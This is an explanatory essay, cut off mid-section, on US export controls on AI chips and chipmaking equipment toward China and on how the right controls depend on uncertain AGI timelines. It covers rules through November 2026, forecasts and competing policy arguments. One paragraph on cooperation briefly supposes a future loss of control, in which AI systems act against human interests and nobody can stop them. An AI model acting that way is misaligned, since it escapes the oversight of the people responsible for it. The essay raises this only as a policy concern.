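# How to choose AI chip export controls when AGI timelines are uncertain

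## What the chip controls do and how far AGI forecasts disagree

The United States uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A company that wants to send a listed item to China must first get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since October 2022, BIS has generally reviewed applications for advanced chips with a presumption of refusal. The controls are meant to restrict China's compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems, and therefore the AI that its military and intelligence services could use.

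What the controls achieve may depend on how soon AI becomes much more capable. Forecasters usually measure this by when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The chips China can get in the next three years matter a great deal if AGI is three years away, but if it is thirty years away, the chip industry China builds in the meantime may matter more. A policy that limits China's chip supply now could make it harder to limit its chip industry later. Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from next year to the next century.

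### Four routes to compute

A Chinese AI developer can import chips, design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them, buy chips from Chinese factories, or rent time on chips that sit in another country. The American controls now reach all four routes, though not equally. (Smuggling is a way around the first.)

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the matrix multiplications that AI models run on. BIS grades them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, and Nvidia's H200 scores slightly less. Refusing an export licence for such chips has the most immediate effect of any of the controls, because the buyer can't use undelivered chips to train models this year.

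These chips include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory layers that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data, especially when they run a trained model, so a fast processor with slow memory makes a poor AI chip. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced the control on HBM in December 2024. It mainly targets China's own accelerators, since a Chinese factory that can make a decent processor still needs HBM.

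Chipmaking equipment means the machines that make advanced chips, such as the lithography tools that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Denying China this equipment works slowly, because it limits the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can make in later years but leaves China with the chips it already has. It therefore also limits how far China can go in replacing foreign chips and equipment with its own (indigenization).

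The foreign-factory route needs a different sort of rule, because a Chinese firm can send a design file to a contract manufacturer in Taiwan and import nothing until the chips are finished. BIS therefore tells manufacturers and packaging firms to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption no longer applies if the designer has US approval or if the manufacturer shows, by one of a few permitted means, that the chip is not restricted.

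Remote access, which means renting computing power on chips that stay in another country, remained open the longest. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014 (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in somebody else's Malaysian data centre, even if exporters needed a licence to ship it the same chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Tran called cloud rental a "path of least resistance" for firms under restriction.

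### From October 2022 to the H200 licences

In October 2022, BIS first required licences to export advanced chips to anywhere in China, and it also limited exports of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that stayed just inside the limits, mainly by slowing the links between chips. A year later, BIS rewrote the technical thresholds and extended the controls to more products and countries. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law bulletin, describes these changes as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which was much weaker at raw computation.

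In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, added controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models (the numbers that a model learns in training) and sorted countries into three tiers. China and other countries under a US arms embargo made up the third tier. Each country in the middle tier was to have a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law-firm summary. A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances. The administration reasoned that chips exported freely to other countries would end up serving China, through resale or rental. Industry and several allies objected, and in May 2025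 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was never enforced, but its formal repeal took another eighteen months.

The next change loosened the controls. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect and replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of roughly H200 class. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Because of that last condition, new Nvidia chips do not become eligible as they are released, so the permitted chips fall further behind the frontier every year unless BIS amends the rule.

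The exporter has to certify a good deal more:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.
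- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory visit has a second function. Taiwanese factories make the chips, and BIS could have let them travel straight to China. Sending them through the United States first allows the government to collect a 25% tariff on the way in, as Tang and Tran explain. (The US Constitution forbids a tax on exports, which is presumably why the charge takes this roundabout form.)

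China could buy far more H200s than the United States in a given year without breaching the 50% cap. As BIS words it, the cap compares totals for one product, and American data centres bought their H200s some time ago and have begun to retire them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than double the number of comparable accelerators Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They also put the H200 at about six times the power of the H20, previously the best chip China could lawfully buy.

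### How many H200s China received

Far fewer than a million. Nvidia reports these sales in dollars and not in chips, so an estimate has to come from fragments.

In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, disclosed that H200 deliveries to China had begun in very limited numbers, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). In the quarter Nvidia reported in August, H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a weak source reposted on a Chinese news portal, cites unnamed insiders as saying that ByteDance and Tencent had each just received about 10,000 chips. American licences allowed each Chinese company up to 100,000.

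Beijing had also been blocking imports, and in August it began to approve them case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In February, Tang and Tran had described the same attitude among Chinese regulators, who were reportedly tying approval of foreign chips to purchases of domestic ones.

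Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter it reported in November. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company has since stopped shipping them and has left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced the halt on an earnings call on 17 November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described the halt as a sign that the licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing might not last.

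If Nvidia received $25,000 per chip, an assumed price, then $2.4 billion is 96,000 chips, and the previous quarter adds at most 36,000. The two quarters together come to at most about 165,000 chips at $20,000 each, or about 110,000 at $30,000. The true figure could be lower, since "Hopper" may include some H20s and the revenue may include other hardware. A reasonable guess is around 100,000 H200s sold in 2026, a tenth of what the licences might have allowed. Some of those chips may be sitting in Hong Kong without power.

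### The November 2026 rule

While limits on chip sales were loosening slightly, BIS was preparing to stop Chinese companies from renting chips. As a first step, BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May reminding exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. This requirement covered a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian company that rented its machines to a Chinese company.

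The rule that does cover remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the Federal Register published it, after BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The press release from BIS (2026) is dated 15 November. Because it is an interim final rule, it is binding now, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. The text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. The term does not indicate how capable the systems are.

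The central provision requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that they know will supply a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. Perkins Coie's conversion for the diffusion rule equates 790 million TPP with 50,000 chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 H200-class chips, or fewer if the chips are newer. ByteDance's reported 10,000 H200s would be about 13 times the threshold.

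BIS has tried to close the obvious loopholes. Data centres networked into a single working system count as one. An operator that bought its chips for another purpose needs a licence when it takes on a large Chinese tenant. Operators that already had such tenants must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or risk losing access to future exports. The text of the rule still seems to let a developer avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Tang and Tran had raised this problem with thresholds months earlier, and members of their working group thought a regulator might have to set the limit at a tenth of the size of the job it wanted to catch.

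Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high there. American companies that report what they ship are exempt. Contract manufacturers have fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced logic chips. The diffusion rule is formally gone. BIS also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a downgrade in the export-control system.

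The rule lets the government cut off remote access but does not commit it to doing so. BIS will review licence applications for remote access case by case, without a presumption of refusal, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next. The rule also applies only to chips that leave the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre on American soil and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export-control authority to cloud services directly.

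### When forecasters expect AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the US policy research organization RAND, is the best single collection of AGI forecasts. It compares expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from trends in computing power. Its definition of AGI is nearly the same as the one above.

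The latest large survey of AI researchers available to Sarma and colleagues dates from 2023. Its median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the time needed for deployment across the economy, but that explains only part of it, and perhaps not the larger part. Katja Grace and colleagues, who wrote the questionnaire, told respondents in both cases to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and asked about all tasks in one case and all occupations in the other. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would take another seven decades to become possible to automate. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, and the RAND report itself notes that different framings of a single definition can move the answers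 by ten to fifteen years.

The survey answers have also shifted over time. A survey one year earlier had put the first median at 2060, which is 13 years later, and the second at 2164. Prediction markets and the compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s, and some heads of leading AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Nearly every method has moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat that agreement as some evidence for earlier dates, but stress that the field has almost no resolved forecasts to check anyone's record against. They also found that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

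The survey is now three years old, which is a long time in this field. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon had been about one hour in March 2025. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over six more doublings, which at that pace would happen in the autumn of 2028.

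This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it is not a forecast of AGI. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check, and most employers would not accept success only half the time. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether skill at such tasks carries over to most economically valuable work.

Informed commentators with the same evidence that month still disagreed widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. But he also gave about a 20%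 chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, only about two years away. His median alone doesn't show that chance, which may matter just as much for choosing a policy.

### Timeline bands and three reference policies

In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Three bands are enough to compare the policies that follow. A short timeline means AGI by the end of 2029, a medium one means 2030 to 2035, and a long one means after 2035. These boundaries are conventions, and several forecasts span more than one band.

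| Forecast | What it dates | Date | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some heads of AI laboratories, early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years | Short, or the start of medium |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Short, or the start of medium |
| Prediction markets and compute-based models | AGI, on varying definitions | 2030s | Medium or long |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Long |
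| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | Long |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Long |

Most of the later dates are for something harder to achieve than AGI as the bands define it. AI that does most valuable work as well as people would come before AI that does every task better, possibly by many years. The survey medians and Erdil's 2040 are therefore best read as late estimates for AGI as defined here. This shifts some weight out of the long band, though nobody can say how much.

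On the policy side, the actual rules have too many moving parts to compare one by one, and three simplified policies will stand in for them:

- **Full denial** blocks chips, remote access and chipmaking equipment.
- **Capped sales** blocks equipment while selling older chips in limited numbers.
- **Open sales** sells all but the newest chips, without a limit on volume.

American policy has not matched any of these options exactly. From October 2023 until the end of 2025, it came fairly close to full denial for the best chips, but it left remote access unrestricted and allowed sales of the weaker H20 for much of that time. The January 2026 rule is a version of capped sales with a high cap. The November rule adds a restriction on remote access, which would be part of full denial if BIS chooses to use it that way. Since Nvidia stopped shipping, the supply of licensed chips has resembled full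 denial, whatever the licences permit. Smuggled chips, which Nanos and colleagues put at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth, have reached China under every version of the rules.

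## The argument that the right controls depend on the timeline

Many people who write about chip controls argue for tight controls if AGI is close and looser ones if it is far off. Their argument has four premises.

1. If AGI comes soon, it will matter greatly how much more compute the United States has than China at that moment.
2. China cannot replace the missing American chips before then.
3. If AGI comes late, China will have replaced them.
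4. In the meantime, the controls speed up that replacement and cost American firms sales.

A government that accepts all four premises and expects AGI in 2028 should withhold chips. If it expects AGI in 2045, it should sell them, because withholding them would hurt it for two decades and its advantage would be gone by the end. None of the premises is obviously false, but people dispute all of them. The argument is much stronger for chips than for chipmaking equipment.

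### Who argues from which premise

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research organization, laid out the reasoning in its March 2025 brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The brief compares the views of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Amodei expected transformative AI within two or three years and wanted stronger controls. Thompson thought withholding chips would mainly create a competitor in an industry the United States dominates. ICLE adds that this would happen if the big advances took ten years or more. ICLE does not take a side. It quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expected the restrictions to make China the winner "long-term, unless AI does something in the short-term".

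The dispute is less about dates than this pairing suggests. Much of Thompson's case in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* is about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's most advanced chips. He argues that as long as China needs those chips, it has a strong reason not to start a war that would destroy the factories, and that the controls weaken that reason. This concern applies whether AGI is three years away or thirty. According to ICLE, Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips but strengthen those on chipmaking equipment, which is similar to a capped-sales policy with no cap.

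Sam Winter-Levy, writing for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024), interviewed dozens of officials, analysts and companies and sorted their views on AI exports into three strategies. Under a strategy of control, the United States keeps advanced chips, large computing clusters and the weights of the best models within a small club of allies. Under a strategy of diffusion, it spreads American technology as fast as it can, so that other countries build on it rather than on Chinese alternatives. Under a strategy of leverage, it trades access to chips for concessions, which might concern AI, such as security standards for data centres, or other matters, such as a country's dealings with Huawei.

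Winter-Levy was writing mostly about exports to third countries such as the Gulf states, but the account of what divides the camps applies to China too. Advocates of control often expect sudden breakthroughs soon, in which case even a brief delay to a rival may be worthwhile. A short delay achieves very little if AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, which is what advocates of diffusion often expect. The strategy of using chips as leverage depends instead on how good the alternatives are, because that determines what Washington can ask in return. It therefore loses value as Chinese production grows, whatever happens to AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the chokepoint is already weakening, because developers adapt their algorithms and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it.

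Even if the camps are divided over timing, their views on it may not have decided their positions. Winter-Levy notes that much of the support for diffusion comes from American businesses, which want the sales. Amodei's company competes with Chinese AI developers, which the controls hold back. ICLE quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who takes the dates given by heads of AI companies seriously but adds a few years because of their incentives, which gives him a date of 2030 or a little later.

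Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) makes the plainest conditional case for loosening. The commentary starts from a question in an essay by Tal Feldman and the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan: is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, coming soon? It argues that AI progress has reached a plateau. Scaling up models seems to have stopped bringing much improvement, the leading models have become hard to tell apart, and future gains will come from useful applications.

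That answer is out of date, because recent progress does not look like a plateau. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, and the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. The time horizons that METR measured in November were also still growing fast.

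It could still be true that the United States should loosen the controls if superintelligence is far away. But even if an imminent superintelligence would justify a blockade, something else might justify one too, such as the military uses of existing AI. Brookings gives two further reasons for loosening the controls. One is that they have not worked very well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable models despite them and Zhipu built one on Huawei's chips. If so, that is a reason to loosen the controls on short timelines too, so it can't support a policy that varies with the timeline.

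The other reason is commercial, and it does depend on timing, because the United States would lose more of the Chinese market the longer it stayed out. But it assumes that China would buy the chips, which is doubtful given Beijing's own limits on H200 imports. "Not imminent" also covers a wide range of dates. AGI in 2031 would not be imminent in the commentary's sense, yet chips sold in 2027 could still be running then.

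### What a compute lead is worth if AGI comes soon

In January 2025, Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips too, he expected a "bipolar world", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. Anthropic now expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028.

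Compute matters in two ways, with different implications for the controls. The first is running AI systems. Patel, quoted by ICLE, points out that training a model does almost nothing by itself, and that the economic and military effects come from using it at scale. If two countries have equally good AI but one has ten times the compute, that country can run about ten times as many copies. On this view, the relevant quantity is a country's total compute, and every chip withheld reduces it a little.

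Training, the other use, has more of a threshold, because a country may need only one laboratory with one large enough cluster. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. American chips were also better. But the biggest training cluster at the time had around 100,000 chips, about 2% of China's projected total. Harithas concluded that China could match the largest American clusters for some years by concentrating its chips, including smuggled ones.

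That would stop working once a single frontier model needed millions of chips, which he expected by 2030 if the trend continued. Three million chips would be about 65% of that 4.6 million. The controls would therefore achieve little in the near term and much more later, the reverse of the common argument.

A weakness in Harithas's reversal is that the cost of training a model of any given quality falls over time. Amodei put the rate at roughly a factor of four a year in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. If that rate continued, a system that took three million chips to train in 2030 would take 750,000 in 2031 and fewer than 200,000 in 2032, so China would still reach it, but later.

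The same rate gives a rough way to convert a compute advantage into time. If Chinese developers benefit from falling costs at the same pace and only compute holds them back, the delay in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of four. A threefold advantage then means a delay of about ten months, and an elevenfold advantage about 21 months. These crude figures are close to what advocates of the controls expect. Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months at least. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, and it thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible.

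If the timeline is short, tight controls might gain a year or two. That matters a great deal only if something happens in that time that the other side can't later undo or match. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that became popular together in American policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. People who make the common argument for tight controls mention the first belief but also rely on the other two without stating them.

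People can accept the first and reject the rest. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy cites, argue that general-purpose technologies have usually changed the balance of power slowly and indirectly, by spreading across many industries. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and slow adoption afterwards has much less reason to value a 20-month lead. The best counterargument is that AI increasingly does AI research. If the better system also improves faster, an early lead grows, and Anthropic argues that this is already beginning to happen.

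### How long China needs to replace the chips

The evidence that China can't replace American chips in the next few years is fairly good. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports that, until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC in Taiwan, which made it a larger supplier to Huawei than China's own factories. ICLE cites the analyst Gregory Allen as saying that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, had planned to make hundreds of thousands of wafers a month in its most advanced process but has been limited to the low tens of thousands.

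Besides replacing restricted chips, Chinese developers smuggle them, rent them and find ways to use fewer. Until recently, they could also buy weaker ones. Harithas projected that at the end of 2025, 2.7 million of China's 4.6 million accelerators would be American designs modified for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. This suggests that the controls of those years were looser than people on both sides tend to assume, and it makes the record a poor test of what full denial would do.

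Amodei is the most useful source on longer timelines because he roughly agrees with Thompson about China's chip industry in the long run. Asked by ChinaTalk about Nvidia's warning that the controls help Huawei, he conceded that China probably will catch up over 10 to 15 years. But he called a period that long "almost irrelevant", since he expected the critical years to be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest.

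It is harder to say whether 10 to 15 years is the right figure. If Huawei's output in 2027 is 2% of Nvidia's, it has to grow fiftyfold relative to Nvidia's to catch up. To do that by 2035, its yearly growth factor would have to be about 1.6 times Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output doubled in a year, for example, Huawei's would have to more than triple. Catching up by 2040 would require a yearly growth factor about 1.35 times Nvidia's. On the roadmaps that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output instead halves relative to Nvidia's in 2027. Huawei isn't the whole Chinese industry, and China may not need to match Nvidia to have enough compute for its purposes. Still, catching up by the mid-2030s would require a sharp reversal of this trend fairly soon.

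Equipment is the main limit on China's chip production. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. SMIC instead uses older machines to print each layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. Thompson thought SMIC would make little further progress until a Chinese supplier developed EUV. Harithas warns against assuming that China must follow the same path. Experts doubted that either generation of lithography would work, and China came to dominate electric cars without mastering the combustion engine.

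The third premise therefore depends partly on policy. If the United States and its allies keep China from getting good chipmaking equipment, China may still lack enough chips of its own in 2036, and withholding American chips would still have some effect. If they sell the equipment, China could replace American chips with its own well before 2035. The common argument bases the choice of controls on a fixed date for this replacement, but the controls help determine that date.

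### Whether the controls speed up replacement

When the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Thompson predicted that the action would spur China to invest in the kinds of components it had been content to import. Advocates of diffusion have a precedent in satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign competitors grow.

Defenders of the controls answer that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says that Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and that their strategy since has been to buy American chips while building up their own industry. Anthropic points out that China's main industrial programme and its state chip fund both began years before the controls. It also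 quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow the push for self-sufficiency.

The effort began before the controls, so they did not cause it, but it is unclear how much they have sped it up. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has an obvious reason to order from Huawei. Selling chips would not necessarily reverse this effect, because Beijing can use its import approvals to protect Huawei's market even if Washington allows exports.

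Chip controls and equipment controls also have opposite effects on China's replacement of foreign chips with its own. Refusing to sell chips increases demand for Chinese ones. Equipment controls make Chinese chips scarcer and worse for as long as Chinese toolmakers lag behind, though they may also encourage those toolmakers. Asking whether "the controls" accelerate China's independence hides this difference.

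Chip and equipment controls also differ in their commercial costs. ICLE cites SemiAnalysis, which found that American equipment makers replaced their lost Chinese sales with sales to other customers within a few quarters, and that their first 24 months under the controls were among their best ever. Nvidia loses sales in China, but the controls on equipment and memory also hurt its Chinese competitors. If AGI is far off, the fourth premise gives some reason to sell chips and almost none to sell equipment. Long timelines therefore support something like Thompson's policy more than they support a general loosening.

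### How soon the rules take effect

Some critics go further and argue that the controls matter little on any timeline. If AGI comes within two or three years, the important chips and factories already exist or are under construction, so new rules come too late. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about five years from announcement to first production, and industrial policy can't work much faster than that. If AGI comes slowly, these critics say, chips will end up with whoever can earn the most from them, through smuggling or rental if necessary. The countries that gain will be those that use AI best, wherever the chips are made or kept.

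The first half of the argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A Chinese company that receives a shipment of chips needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to install them and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A change in the chip rules therefore affects new Chinese models after one to two and a half years, though it affects how many existing models China can run sooner. Changes to the equipment rules take longer, because a factory has to install the equipment and bring production up to speed before anybody can install the chips. A reasonable estimate is about five years. The one long precedent fits this estimate. The ban on selling EUV machines to China dates from 2019, and by 2023 it was clearly limiting the chips that SMIC could make. The effect on AI models followed a year or two later.

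These lags are informed guesses. Applied to rules adopted in December 2026, they give roughly the following picture.

| AGI arrives | Effect of a new chip rule | Effect of a new equipment rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Too late for training, some effect on how many systems China can run | None |
| 2028–2029 | Growing effect on training | None |
| 2030–2031 | Full effect | Only just beginning |
| 2032–2035 | Full effect, unless Chinese chips have improved a good deal | Growing |
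| After 2035 | Depends on how far China has replaced American chips | Possibly the largest, unless China builds comparable machines |

Chip rules can therefore still matter for most of the short band, though the critics are right about AGI in 2027 and right that new equipment rules can do nothing before about 2031. Their point applies much less to loosening controls than to tightening them. The existing controls have had years to take effect, and if the United States began selling chips freely tomorrow, those chips would be running in Chinese data centres by the end of 2027. Dropping an old restriction could do harm even if it's too late to gain much from a new one.

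The second half of the criticism assumes that anyone can rent compute, which was roughly true until this autumn. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. But leading developers prefer to own their clusters or have exclusive use of them, partly because they need control over how the machines are set up. A government can also cut off rented compute or seize it in a crisis, and the November rule gives Washington the authority to cut it off in many cases. Who holds the chips also affects which countries can use AI widely, since a country short of compute has to ration it.

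Defenders of the controls add that most of the probability lies between the two cases usually compared, AGI almost at once and AGI decades from now. ICLE's two scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives within three years or after ten, also leave out the years in between. From 2029 to 2035, chip controls would have had time to work and China would probably not yet have caught up, so that is plausibly when the controls would be most valuable.

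This is the best reply to the critics, but its strength depends on the forecast. It fits the prediction markets well and Ege Erdil's forecast less well. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosive advance before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These are not quite the same event, but if they are treated as one, only about 30% of the probability falls between 2029 and 2040, and half falls later. For someone with that forecast, the periods before 2029 and after 2040 deserve more attention than the years between.

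### Whether controls obstruct cooperation

The common argument assumes that a short timeline makes an American lead more valuable, but some people who expect AGI very soon conclude the opposite. They think the greatest danger is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them. A Chinese lead would be a smaller problem. Their remedy would be an agreement between the United States and China to pause or limit development. They argue that chip controls make such an agreement less likely by convincing Chinese leaders that Washington wants to hold China back.

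The American lead may also be an obstacle to a treaty. China is unlikely to sign one that keeps it in second place, and an equal limit would require the United States to wait while China caught up. The larger the lead, the more the United States would have to give up. The major nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War came only after the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American arsenal.

Amodei gave the best reply in the ChinaTalk interview. If the United States and China are level, he argued, neither can risk slowing down, because each has to fear what the other builds and might do with it. A country that is two years ahead could use six months to make its systems safe and still be in front. American companies can slow down together because the same law binds them all, but no authority can bind both countries. He favoured trying to cooperate and expected modest results, perhaps making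 things 10% safer, unless somebody produced compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. Anthropic has since gone further and argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the American lead is large.

The reply works only if the lead is long enough and the leader uses it for safety. A lead of several months, which is Anthropic's own lower estimate of the present one, is too short to allow a six-month delay. On the rough conversion above, a two-year lead needs a compute advantage of about sixteen to one, more than Anthropic expects even from tighter controls. The controls also don't require American companies to slow down once they are ahead, and although Amodei's remark about a common law is true, Congress would still have to pass such a law.

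The objection also doesn't show that selling chips would build any trust. Amodei had heard second-hand that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety, though the controls were already in force and may have been part of the reason. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement, as in Winter-Levy's strategy of leverage, but not if it has already relaxed them for nothing. So the prospect of cooperation is a stronger reason to say publicly what China could do to have the controls lifted than to lift them first, at least until there is some sign that Beijing would respond.

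## Scenario matrices and what they say about chip controls

A government can choose its chip controls without first deciding which AGI forecast to believe. It can write down several possible futures, work out how each policy would do in each one, and look for a policy that avoids the worst results. Planners call these futures scenarios, and may include ones they think are unlikely.

Military planners already work this way. Governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they think the odds are low. Sarma and colleagues, who give these examples, think a scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would catch the government unprepared.

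*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes an exercise of this kind that Canada's government co-hosted in March 2025. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on five futures for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The organizers picked futures that would bring out neglected risks, and asked participants to set aside the question of which was most likely.

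Without such an exercise, people tend to build a forecast into their advice without noticing. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 war games in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Few people have applied scenarios to chip controls. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a forum post, includes a request in its addendum for "a lot more explicit reasoning" about how such policies relate to timelines. The closest published attempts are an essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, which discusses the controls directly, and the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which offers a general method.

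### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

BIS introduced the controls while Sullivan was national security adviser. Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. Their essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, and the website Kritik Bakış later reposted it. It turns on three questions with two answers each:

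- **Does AI progress lead to superintelligence?** Sullivan and Feldman mean AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which has impressive uses but uneven abilities, and which runs into limits at least for a while.
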